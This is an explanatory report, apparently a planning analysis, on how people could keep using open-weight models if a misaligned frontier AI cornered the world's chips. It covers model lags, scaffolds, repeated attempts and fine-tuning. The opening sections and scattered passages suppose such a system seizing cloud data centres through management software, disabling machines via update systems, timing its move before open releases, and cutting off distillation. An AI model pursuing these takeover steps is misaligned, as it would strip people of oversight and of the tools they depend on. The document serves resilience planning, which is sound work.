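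GLM-5.2 passes 6,144 numbers from layer to layer for each token, according to SemiAnalysis. At 16 bits each, that is about 12 kilobytes, which a home connection can easily carry while the model is writing. Reading a new 64,000-token prompt sends about 790 megabytes over each link, which takes about a minute at 100 megabits per second.

A volunteer's machine may also go offline without warning. If each of the 16 machines is online 95% of the time, independently of the others, the chain works only 44% of the time. With two machines for each part of the model, it works about 96% of the time. Such a network would be a slow but usable fallback for people without a larger machine, as long as the internet still worked and the frontier system did not interfere.

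### How people could lose the hardware

A frontier system trying to deprive humans of computing power would probably start with the largest data centres. They are easy to find, and five companies own most of the capacity. The system might not need to enter the buildings, because people who rent chips depend on the cloud company's management software, and whoever controls that software can lock them out. The system could then use the chips itself. If it took the five largest owners' chips and humans kept all the rest, it would have about two and a half times as much computing power as humans. If humans kept only 1% of the rest, it would have about 240 times as much, even if the other 99% were destroyed rather than captured.

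Machines that people own outright are harder to seize, but many accept updates from the manufacturer, and an attacker who controlled the update system could disable many of them at once. A machine kept off the internet avoids this risk. It can still run a model for people in the same room or on the same local network, but it can't serve anyone further away or join a pool of machines over the internet.

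Electricity is a more basic weakness. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that the world's AI chips needed over 10 gigawatts in January 2026, about twice as much as New York City. That is roughly 670 watts per H100-equivalent, so eight H200s would need at least 5 kilowatts, and perhaps twice that with cooling and other equipment. A diesel generator could run such a server while fuel lasted. A Mac Studio uses less power than an electric kettle, and a modest set of solar panels and batteries could power one. Large data centres also have generators, but they would need regular fuel deliveries during a long power cut.

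Even if people kept their machines and electricity, the chips would eventually wear out. Epoch AI says they typically last probably 3 to 6 years. It also notes that sales have grown so fast that the last two years of shipments make up most of the world's capacity. Most chips would therefore still be fairly new when the supply stopped. Companies also replace working chips with more efficient ones, so people who couldn't buy newer chips might keep theirs running longer.

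Chip failures do more damage to a model that needs several chips. If 20% of chips failed each year, only about 17% of eight-chip servers would still have all eight working after one year. But if the owners of 100 such servers pooled their 640 working chips, they could assemble 80 complete servers. After five years they would have enough chips for about 33. They could also switch to a more heavily quantized model that needs fewer chips. Pooling parts requires owners who can find and trust each other, and technicians who can do the repairs.

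## How far released models trail the frontier

Even with surviving copies and working machines, people would have only the models that developers had already released. These are weaker than the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. Researchers measure the difference as a lag or a gap. The lag is how long ago the frontier was at the level of today's best open-weight model, and the gap is the difference in test scores between the frontier and the best open-weight model on the same date.

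Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared it with closed models on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which scores models from different years on a common scale. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337 points, 31 fewer than the leading closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. An earlier Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.1, had reached Kimi's level 93 days before.

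The lag is easier to picture, but the gap is a better guide to how the models would compare at work. If the frontier stood still for two years, a two-year-old model could be as good as the newest one. If an open-weight model caught up with the frontier and a closed developer then made a breakthrough, a week later the lag would be only a week, however large the breakthrough.

### Measures of general ability

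Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4, from March 2023, scores about 126, and its GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. In May 2026, Epoch AI compared the best open-weight model available on each day since the start of the year with the frontier. The open-weight models trailed by an average of 8 points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11) and four months. Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

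The four-month figure depends on what counts as catching up. Index scores are uncertain. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, scores 151.6, with a plausible range of 148 to 159. Epoch therefore recalculated the scores many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up with an earlier frontier model if the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5% of the resamples. This rule is lenient because a model that is probably worse can still pass. When Epoch instead required the open-weight model to have the higher index score, the lag rose to six months.

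An earlier Epoch AI analysis, from October 2025, found an average lag of three months and a gap of about 7 points since January 2023. Open-weight models therefore seem to have fallen slightly further behind in early 2026, though the difference is small compared with the effect of changing the rule.

Raschka's figures mostly give the lag on the day a model's weights came out. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind the frontier at release, Kimi K3 was 95 and DeepSeek-R1 was 130. Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model in December 2026, was 175 days behind. The lag is smallest on release day and grows until a better open-weight model appears. Kimi K3's weights came out in late July 2026, about 100 days before those of K3.1 Pro. If no better open-weight model came out in between, the lag had reached about 195 days when K3.1 Pro came out. A misaligned system that could choose when to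 act would therefore benefit from acting just before a major open release.

The gap also changes from month to month. Mozilla put it at five points on Epoch AI's index on 1 September 2026, below the average of eight. Epoch AI scored Claude Fable 5.1 at 166 in October and Claude Fable 5.2 at 174 in November. If Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Fable 5.1 on Epoch's index, as it does on the one Raschka used, the gap was back to eight points in November.

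Government testers have found longer lags. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier in April 2026. CAISI borrowed its method from school examinations, treating each model as a student and each task as an exam question. It estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each task, using the formula

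chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

CAISI reports ability on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten, the odds being the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, a difference that multiplies the odds by about 14. If DeepSeek V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving a task, the formula gives GPT-5.5 a 93% chance. If DeepSeek's chance is 10%, GPT-5.5's is 61%. On a task that DeepSeek solves 99% of the time, GPT-5.5 can improve the success rate by at most one percentage point. People who relied on an open-weight model would therefore notice the gap mainly on hard tasks.

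Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did somewhat better. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), its overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

All these comparisons use large open-weight models on suitable hardware, and people with only a gaming card would be further behind.

### Cyber skills

People would need some skill at hacking to defend their machines against a frontier system. In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), put the overall lag of leading open-weight models at four to seven months. AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a code, and also tested them on longer simulated attacks. GLM-5.2 did about as well on the short tasks as the best models from four months earlier. On the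 longer attacks, it only matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the lag in these skills seems to have shortened. AISI also thinks its tests slightly underestimate open-weight models, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. But it warns against assuming that open-weight models will soon repeat the latest advances. The models that GLM-5.2 matched came out before Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which in April 2026 showed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen.

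The British and American institutes then tested Kimi K3 together. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes results from ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. But it never reached the most serious stage, which lets an attacker run any code on the target, while the best closed models reached that stage for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. Kimi K3's overall score doesn't show this gap because it includes credit for earlier stages.

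Epoch AI later found a lag near the upper end of AISI's range. It built a cyber version of its index from about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test how well models construct attacks. In October 2026, Barry reported in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on this index, matched the score the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Lyptus Research measured the length of hacking tasks that models could handle and found a lag of about 5.7 months, according to The Decoder. AISI, Epoch and Lyptus used different tests, but their results are all compatible with a lag of about six months.

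Skills unrelated to hacking can show a similar lag. Epoch AI tested visual and spatial reasoning with 60 photographs of IKEA furniture at various stages of assembly, and open-weight models trailed closed ones by about seven months.

### Public and private tests

Developers usually report a shorter lag than outsiders do. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro matched closed models from two months earlier, but CAISI put it eight months behind. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 in ability. Opus 4.7 was two months old at the time, while the closed model that CAISI judged equal to GLM-5.2 was six months old.

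One reason is that many benchmarks are public. Some of their questions may end up in a model's training data, and the model can then do well partly by remembering answers. Developers can also adjust training to raise the score on a well-known test, which may not help much with other tasks. Both are harder with a private benchmark, whose owner keeps the questions secret. Epoch mentions evidence that open-weight models do worse than closed ones on private tests, and says its four-month estimate may be too short as a result.

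An open-weight model's lag on a benchmark is the time between a closed model first passing a certain score, such as 40%, and an open-weight model passing the same score. In results up to about May 2026, the lag is roughly 4 to 6 months on nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on eight private ones. On both kinds, it was shortest around January 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 came out, and has grown since.

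CAISI's scores for GLM-5.2 and two closed models, in percent, show how much depends on the choice of test.

| Test | Access | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (school mathematics) | Public | 98.6 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | Public | 91.4 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | Public | 75.3 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | Public | 39.3 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
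| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | Private | 41.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |

PortBench fits the explanation. GLM-5.2 is 6 points behind GPT-5.5 on the public software test but 36 behind on the private one. But it is also 31 points behind on the hacking puzzles, which are public, so how hard a test is seems to matter as well as whether it is private. When every model gets over 90% of the questions right, a better model has little room to score higher.

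Private tests can also exaggerate the lag. Testers often run open-weight models on another company's servers to keep their questions from the developer, and faults in that company's setup can lower the scores. CAISI avoided this problem with GLM-5.2 by downloading the weights and running them on cloud servers it controlled. It also reproduced some of Z.ai's published scores to check that the model was working properly. GLM-5.2 still fell far behind on PortBench. Some supposedly private tests may also favour closed models, because those models' developers have had access to part of the material.

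In an emergency, people would mostly use the models for new problems, such as a fault in a particular water pump or an unfamiliar piece of malicious software. Private tests resemble this work more closely than public ones, so planners would do better to assume a lag of eight months than four. Even eight may be too short, because large closed developers have more business customers and learn from how those customers use their models. This could give them an extra advantage in practical work that benchmarks don't measure, though that is a guess, since nobody has good data on it.

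### Systems that developers have not released

The comparisons so far involve closed models that outsiders could test. Developers finish their models some time before releasing them, and Epoch points out that they may hold back their most capable ones for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Epoch's May 2026 data include AI co-mathematician, a system that Google DeepMind had not released and that has no index score. Open-weight models are therefore further behind the best systems inside the laboratories than the public record shows. If open-weight models trail released closed models by four months, and developers have each of those closed models for two months before release, the true lag is six months.

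The misaligned system that cornered the chips might be one its developer was still testing. In that case, nobody outside the company would have measured its abilities, and people would learn how far released models trailed it only by competing with it.

Unreleased models can already be useful in serious research. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers, working separately, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics, so fixing a few programs will not remove them. They do not affect the newer standards that the US government has approved to resist quantum computers, and the companies do not consider them an immediate threat to the public. Both companies still plan to move their own systems to the newer standards in the first half of 2027, instead of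 several years from now.

The companies did not disclose how the work was divided between the models and the researchers. They also withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries, so outsiders cannot calculate how long the companies had been ahead of the public. The unreleased models might have been far stronger than the released ones, or the researchers might have been the first to apply a model of that strength to the right problem.

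Anthropic and OpenAI did not mention open-weight models in the announcement, and without their methods outsiders cannot give Kimi K3.1 Pro the same problem under the same conditions. The announcement is therefore not evidence that open-weight models cannot find such weaknesses, and it would be a mistake to add the discovery to the measured gap. News about cryptography also prompted Raschka's comparison, but he counted only publicly available closed models and noted that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

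### If new releases stopped

If the misaligned system stopped new open-weight releases, the best open-weight model's lag would grow by one day every day, as it already does between releases. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the frontier when its weights came out and, 29 days later, 93 days behind. A year after release, it would be 429 days behind, or about 14 months, if no successor had come out.

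The lag would grow at that rate whether or not the frontier was moving. The gap would grow only as fast as the frontier improved:

gap after t years = gap at the start + frontier's annual rise × t

If the gap starts at 8 points on Epoch's index and the frontier rises by 14 points a year, the gap will be 22 points after one year without new open-weight releases and 36 after two. GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 24 points apart, so after one year people might be at nearly as great a disadvantage as someone using GPT-4 against an opponent with GPT-5. This assumes that a point represents the same difference in capability at the top of the index as lower down, which is uncertain.

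The assumed rate of 14 points a year lies between two rates calculated from Epoch's published scores. The frontier rose about 10 points a year between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5.2, it rose 24 points in about 15 months, or 19 points a year. At that rate, an 8-point gap would grow to 27 points after one year. These rates are approximate, partly because Epoch recalculates old scores when it adds new results.

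If AI speeds up its own development, the gap could grow much faster. Suppose the frontier starts out advancing at 14 points a year and that rate doubles every year. The frontier then gains about 20 points in the first year and 40 in the second, so the gap grows from 8 points to 28 and then to about 69. A system that had captured most of the world's chips could also train larger models than anyone can today. But it might hold off on training a stronger successor that it could not control, which would slow the gap's growth.

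At the frontier's pace of 14 points a year, an 8-point gap corresponds to a lag of almost seven months, longer than the measured four. Most of the difference comes from Epoch's lenient rule for catching up. Under the stricter rule, the lag is six months. The frontier also moves in jumps. Claude Fable 5.2 reached a score 8 points above Fable 5.1's in less than two and a half months, so converting that gap at 14 points a year would overestimate the lag.

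Even if developers could still train new open-weight models, they might find it harder to keep up with the frontier. Their lag may be short partly because they use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, and a frontier system could cut off their access to the stronger models that produce those outputs.

### Long tasks

METR, a research nonprofit, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Mozilla used METR's data to estimate that open-weight models trail the frontier by about 4.4 months on this measure. It gave Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours.

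Tom's Hardware reports Mozilla's calculation that the time horizon of closed models doubles every 5.5 months. At that rate, it grows by a factor of 2^(4.4/5.5), or about 1.74, in 4.4 months. An open-weight model 4.4 months behind a model with a 12-hour horizon would therefore have a horizon of 12 ÷ 1.74, or about 6.9 hours. These figures are rough, because Mozilla describes its method as a simplified reproduction. Mozilla also estimates that the horizon of open-weight models doubles every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months. AISI's cyber tests do show the lag shrinking, but Epoch's index doesn't, so it would be rash to count on open-weight models catching up.

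A difference between 12 hours and 6.9 may seem modest, but it can matter a great deal on longer work. Suppose a model's chance of success halves with every additional time horizon:

chance of success = 0.5^(task length ÷ time horizon)

On a 24-hour task, a model with a 12-hour horizon succeeds 25% of the time and a model with a 6.9-hour horizon succeeds about 9% of the time.

| Task length | 12-hour horizon | 6.9-hour horizon | Advantage of the stronger model |
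|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 89% | 82% | 1.1 times |
| 12 hours | 50% | 30% | 1.7 times |
| 24 hours | 25% | 9% | 2.8 times |
| 48 hours | 6% | 0.8% | 7.8 times |

The halving rule assumes that a model is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every hour of a task and can never recover from one. Both assumptions may be wrong. A model that tests its own work may find and correct a mistake. Most of the difficulty of a real task may also lie in one step, so a model that gets past it will probably finish. And a model may fail some long tasks because it lacks a particular skill, in which case it would have failed a short version too.

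A gentler rule would be that doubling the length of a task halves the odds of success, with each model still succeeding half the time at its own horizon. The stronger model would then have a 33% chance of completing a 24-hour task, and the weaker one 22%. On a 48-hour task, the chances would be 20% and 13%. However long the task, the stronger model would never succeed more than 1.74 times as often as the weaker one. The two models' horizons are the same in both calculations, so we can't tell from time horizons alone how badly the weaker model would do on much longer tasks.

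Tests on a simulated corporate network suggest that the disadvantage can be severe. AISI's exercise, The Last Ones, requires an attacker to complete 32 steps in order, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, about 60% as far as the best American models, which reached step 28.5. But it finished the whole attack in only one of ten attempts, while the two most successful closed models finished in six and seven of ten, making them six or seven times as useful to someone who needed the whole attack completed. Ten attempts is a small sample, and the exercise has no defenders.

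These comparisons give every model the same token limit, but the two sides in a real conflict would not have equal limits. GPT-5.3 Codex, an OpenAI model for programming, had a time horizon of 3.1 hours on Lyptus Research's hacking tasks with a limit of two million tokens, and 10.5 hours with a limit of ten million. A frontier system with captured data centres could use far more computing power on each task than the people opposing it, so its practical advantage could be larger than the test results imply.

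AISI can't tell from its results whether a model stalls because it lacks the skill for the next step or because it loses track of a long plan. The cause would matter to people relying on open-weight models. An expert could do a step the model lacked the skill for and then hand the task back, but if the model lost track of the plan, people would have to divide the work into shorter tasks and check each result before going on.

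## Getting more from a model without changing its weights

A model's score depends partly on how people use it. Someone who can't change its weights can still improve its performance by giving it more time to work or better surrounding software, which developers call a scaffold or harness. This software gives the model tools, memory, repeated attempts and checks.

### What a scaffold adds

A model on its own only turns text into more text. When it writes a command, a scaffold can run it and add the result to the model's context, so the model can use a calculator or run a program and read the error message. A scaffold can also search a stored collection of documents for relevant pages, so a model that learned nothing about a particular pump in training could work from the pump's manual.

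Users can also let a model reason for longer before it answers, ask it the same question many times, or have a second model check its work. Other scaffolds divide a long job into parts. APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026) describes one called IronCurtain, which looks for security flaws in software. A coordinating model reads a journal of the work so far and chooses which specialised agent acts next, so no single agent has to keep the whole investigation in memory.

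Scaffolds are tiny compared with weights. One discussed later in this section is a single file of about 1,700 lines, which people could easily store on the same disk as the model.

### The same model with different scaffolds

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five closed models with three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks that involve browsing the web, reading files and multi-step reasoning. The simplest scaffold let the model alternate between thinking and acting, another made it write a plan first, and the third divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater. On the harder tasks, the choice of scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy by 28 percentage points and GPT-5.5's by only 6. The 28-point figure excludes runs spoiled by a software fault, and falls to 14 if those runs count as failures. The simplest scaffold also used a different web tool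 from the other two, which may explain part of the effect.

Results on repairing real software vary as much. According to the survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33.6% of SWE-bench tasks with one scaffold and 53.6% with another. The newer Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%. More complicated scaffolds did not reliably do better, and a minimal one came within a percentage point of the best. People in an emergency might therefore get most of the benefit from a simple scaffold.

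The effect can be smaller still, and a badly chosen scaffold can hurt performance. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested four models from the Qwen, DeepSeek and Gemma families on banking conduct rules, using five scaffolds. Averaged over the models, the scaffolds scored between 87.3% and 92.1%. One Qwen model got 93.6% of cases right when a reviewer checked its work, but 82.1% when it had to search for the rules. One DeepSeek model scored about the same with all five scaffolds.

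Letting a model use more computing power on each task can help more than any of these changes. In Lyptus Research's hacking tests, a higher token limit more than tripled one model's time horizon.

*Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) points out that a scaffold can raise a model's average score without enabling it to do anything new, by making it succeed more often on tasks it could already solve. To measure how many tasks are within a model's reach, researchers let it try each one many times and calculate the share it solves at least once, which they call coverage.

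### The repeated-attempts formula

Suppose a model solves a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 5% chance of succeeding on each independent attempt, 50 attempts all fail with probability 0.95^50, or about 8%, so the model succeeds at least once about 92% of the time. With a 1% chance per attempt, it would need about 255 attempts to reach 92%, and with a 0.1% chance, about 2,560. Each attempt takes computing time, which people might be short of.

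The formula gives too high a result when p is an average over tasks of varying difficulty. A model with an average success rate of 5% might have a 5% chance on every task, or it might always solve one task in 20 and never solve the others. In the second case, 50 attempts at each task still solve only 5% of the tasks. If the model has a 10% chance on half the tasks and no chance on the rest, 50 attempts solve about half. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove that the formula gives an upper limit on coverage when p is an average, and that coverage falls below this limit whenever some tasks are harder for the model than others. Statisticians call such attempts correlated, because a model that has failed a task is more likely than average to fail it again.

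The shortfall can be large. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives the example of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model that solves competition mathematics problems 27% of the time on average. The formula predicts that it would solve 96% of them within ten attempts each, but it solves only 61%, because it almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Coverage reaches 98% only after 10,000 attempts per problem. Adding a different model helps less than one might hope, since Google's Gemma-7B mostly struggles with the same problems.

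### Knowing which attempt succeeded

When a model attempts a task 50 times, someone has to choose among the answers. A common method is to take the answer that appears most often. Iyengar reports that on the same mathematics problems, this method gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct the right answer only about 43% of the time, even though at least one attempt was right for 98% of problems. When the model's most common answer is wrong, extra attempts only make that answer more likely to be chosen.

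Using a checker can help, but its errors limit the gain. Suppose the checker accepts a correct answer with probability t and a wrong one with probability f, and people pick at random from the answers it accepts. With a very large number of attempts at one task, the chance that they pick a correct answer approaches

tp / (tp + f(1 − p))

For p = 5%, t = 90% and f = 10%, the limit is about 32%. The 50 attempts almost certainly include a correct answer, but two-thirds of the accepted answers are wrong. If the checker accepts only 1% of wrong answers, the limit rises to 83%, and 50 attempts reach 78%. Adding more AI checkers may not reduce f by much. In one of Iyengar's datasets, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight AI judges.

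*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) measured both limits on practical computer work, such as configuring servers and repairing programs. It compared GLM-5.2 with small models that could run on a consumer device. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved on an easier and a harder set.

| Method | Easier set | Harder set |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, one attempt | 42.0 | 21.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, 32 attempts, Qwen3.5-9B chooses | 54.2 | 35.8 |
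| Qwen3.5-9B, 32 attempts, GLM-5.2 chooses | 64.6 | 44.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, 32 attempts, perfect choice | 85.0 | 56.2 |
| GLM-5.2, one attempt | 72.8 | 62.3 |

When the small model chose among 32 of its own attempts, it did much worse than GLM-5.2 did with a single attempt. On one task, only one of the small model's 32 attempts succeeded, but it rated 31 of them as successes. The checkers in this experiment only read records of the attempts, and they might have done better if they could have run their own tests.

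Repeated attempts are therefore most useful where people can check the results easily and reliably. They can run tests on a program, or use proof-checking software to confirm a mathematical proof. Advice on strategy can't be checked this way, and trying 50 different repairs on a working power station would be too risky.

### AISLE's claim about Mythos

The best-known dispute over scaffolds concerns software flaws. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos Preview model had found thousands of unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. AISLE, a company that builds an AI system for finding and fixing flaws, replied that much of this work did not require a frontier model. *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, by AISLE's founder, Stanislav Fort, describes an experiment with two flaws that Anthropic had showcased.

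The first flaw was a 17-year-old bug in FreeBSD, an operating system, that let an outsider take over a machine. Fort's team cut out the faulty function, added a note on where its data came from, and asked eight small or cheap models, most of them open-weight, to look for security problems. All eight found the bug, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters per token. The second flaw, in the OpenBSD operating system, was subtler. Only GPT-OSS-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, worked out all of it, while Qwen3 32B labeled the code secure.

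To test for false alarms, Fort gave six models the FreeBSD function before and after its repair, three times each. They found the flaw in the original every time, but they also reported a flaw in the repaired version in 12 of 18 runs. At that rate, scanning 1,000 functions, only one of them flawed, would produce about 667 reports. The actual rate would probably be lower, because most sound code looks less suspicious than a recently repaired function.

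Critics objected that AISLE had shown the models where to look. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* adds that the models also received hints about the flaws. Mythos, by contrast, had started from whole codebases. Fort had acknowledged in the original article that the results were an upper bound on what the models would do in a fully autonomous search. *Needles and haystacks*, by Semgrep, which makes code-scanning tools, reports a harder test in which models received the whole OpenBSD file and a plain request to find the vulnerability. None of the five models gave a completely correct answer in eight runs, but three of them were frontier models, so the result is stronger evidence about the limits of a plain request than about open-weight models.

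AISLE replied a week after its first article. In *System Over Model*, Fort presented a simple scanner called nano-analyzer, which goes through every file in a codebase so that nobody has to choose where to look. One call to a model describes the file, a second looks for flaws, and several more rounds try to reject false alarms. On the full 1,653-line FreeBSD file, GPT-OSS-120b found the Mythos flaw in all three runs, GPT-OSS-20b in two and Qwen3 32B in one. False alarms on the repaired file almost disappeared.

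Fort then scanned the FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files, and hundreds of reports passed the automatic checks. The team reviewed the 30 to 40 highest-ranked ones with coding assistants and found several real bugs, some of which FreeBSD's maintainers have confirmed. This answers much of the objection, because the scanner found these bugs without being given their locations. But the full scan used OpenAI's closed GPT-5.4-nano. Open-weight models later found one of the new bugs too, when given the right file.

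clearbluejar, in *System Over Model, Tested*, ran the scanner with two open-weight models on about 50 FreeBSD files, including the one with the Mythos flaw. Both models missed the flaw at first. On reruns of that file, Google's Gemma 4 31B found it 17 times out of 17, and GPT-OSS-20b's report survived the checks in 11 of 14 tries. False alarms were a bigger problem. Gemma's first run produced 30 reports, of which only one was a real defect, and not the one Mythos had found. An extra stage that asked whether an attacker could reach the faulty code cut the 30 reports to five, and it kept the Mythos flaw when clearbluejar fed that in separately. Someone who already knew the answer designed that stage, though, and sells courses on the method.

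In June 2026, Fort went further in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, claiming that AISLE's full system matches Mythos at finding flaws, though not at turning them into attacks. As evidence, Fort counted public credits for finding flaws. AISLE and Anthropic had three each for FreeBSD, while AISLE had five and Anthropic had one in a release of the encryption software OpenSSL. These counts depend on how hard each company searched. AISLE also fine-tunes some of its models, so the results don't show what a scaffold can do alone.

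### Schneier's broader claim

In July 2026, the security expert Bruce Schneier cited AISLE's work in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* to support the more general claim that smaller open models with more sophisticated harnesses can equal frontier models.

The evidence partly supports him on finding flaws. Besides AISLE's results, APNIC reports that IronCurtain repeated some of the frontier findings and discovered new flaws using several models, including the open-weight GLM 5.1. The evidence is much weaker for writing attacks. None of the models in Fort's first experiment thought of the method Mythos had used to fit a large attack into a small space, and nobody tested the alternatives they suggested. In the British and American tests, Kimi K3 never ran its own code through a Chrome flaw, which the best closed models often did. Suvarna and colleagues tested small models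 on general computer work. On the harder tasks, even with 32 attempts and a perfect checker, the best of these models barely matched a single attempt by GLM-5.2, which is itself months behind the frontier.

Schneier's claim also seems to compare an open model in a good scaffold with a frontier model in a simple one. He notes that OpenAI probably used simple scaffolds in the tests he discusses. A misaligned system would have no reason to limit itself to a simple scaffold.

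### The frontier system can use the same methods

Stronger models gain from scaffolds too. On the harder tasks, the most capable Anthropic model gained the most, although Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold. Repeated attempts also help frontier models. On 29 game-programming tasks in *CUA-SWE* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 11 on the first attempt and 18 within three.

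Whether extra attempts narrow the gap between a stronger and a weaker model depends on the task and the measure. On the easier set used by Suvarna and colleagues, GLM-5.2 led their best small model by 17.7 points with one attempt and by 8 points with 32. GLM-5.2 gained fewer points mainly because it started with fewer unsolved tasks, but its share of unsolved tasks fell by a factor of 3.4, from 27.2% to 8%, compared with a factor of 2.8 for the small model.

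The formula shows how the gap can grow before it shrinks. Suppose a weaker model succeeds 5% of the time and a stronger one 15%, with independent attempts and a perfect checker.

| Attempts by each model | Weaker model | Stronger model | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 15% | 10 |
| 10 | 40% | 80% | 40 |
| 50 | 92% | almost 100% | 8 |

The frontier system would probably make more attempts than the people opposing it. With 240 times as much computing power, as in an earlier example, it could make 12,000 attempts to their 50, if each attempt took the same amount of computing. On a task where each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success with the weaker model and a 1% chance with the stronger one, people would succeed about 5% of the time and the frontier system almost always.

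On tasks of fixed difficulty, the frontier system's extra attempts don't matter. If engineers can safely test a control program, a program that an open-weight model gets right on its fortieth try is as good as one a stronger model gets right on its first.

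## How far fine-tuning could narrow the gap

People who have a model's weights can fine-tune the model as well as build software around it, and they might still be able to do so after the supply of new chips stopped. The main fine-tuning methods need different data, machines and skills.

### Learning from worked examples

In supervised fine-tuning, people collect requests and pair each one with a good answer. A training program gives the model a request and the beginning of its answer, reads off the probability that the model assigns to the correct next token, and adjusts the weights slightly to raise that probability. It does this for every token of every answer, trying to reduce a quantity called the loss:

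loss = average of −ln(probability of each correct token)

A token that the model gave a 10% chance adds 2.3 to the total before averaging, while one it gave a 50% chance adds about 0.7.

Someone has to write or check the example answers used for fine-tuning, because the model learns to imitate them, including any mistakes. To train a model to diagnose faults in power stations, engineers might gather a few thousand old fault reports and the repairs that worked. Existing tools make the programming fairly easy, so the engineers' time would probably be scarcer than programming skill.

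Adjusting every weight takes much more memory than running the model. A common setup uses about 16 bytes per parameter, because the program also stores the latest adjustment to each weight and running averages of earlier ones. For GLM-5.2, that comes to 11.9 terabytes, 32 times what the model needs at 4 bits. Holding it all would take at least 85 H200 chips, with 141 gigabytes each.

### Low-rank adapters

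Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids most of this cost. The original weights stay fixed, and the program trains a small set of extra numbers, an adapter, that modifies their effect. A model's weights sit mostly in large tables of numbers, or matrices. Full fine-tuning can change every number in a matrix W, whereas LoRA replaces W with

W + B × A

where B is a tall, narrow matrix and A is a short, wide one. In GLM-5.2, a square matrix 6,144 numbers wide has about 37.7 million entries. With a rank of 16, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, so together they have about 197,000 entries, or 0.5% as many.

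If the adapters for the whole model had 0.5% as many parameters as the model itself, training them would take about 60 gigabytes of memory on top of the 372 gigabytes for the fixed weights at 4 bits. One server with eight H100s could probably hold both, with some room left for working memory. Someone with a gaming card could fine-tune a model of 8 billion parameters this way.

An adapter for GLM-5.2 would be about 7.4 gigabytes, which can be sent over a 100-megabit connection in ten minutes. The full model at 16 bits would take about 33 hours to send. Groups with identical copies of the model could therefore train adapters for different jobs and exchange them. But an adapter has less room for new knowledge than the full set of weights, and developers who want to teach a model a lot of new material usually train all the weights.

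### Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

Reinforcement learning can do without written answers, provided that people have tasks and a way to score attempts at them. The model tries the same task several times, a checker scores each attempt, and the training program compares the scores:

advantage of an attempt = its score − the group's average score

Suppose a model makes eight attempts to repair some code. Two pass the tests and score 1, and six fail and score 0. The average is 0.25, so each successful attempt has an advantage (its score minus the average) of 0.75 and each failed one has −0.25. The training program then makes the choices in attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the choices in the others less likely.

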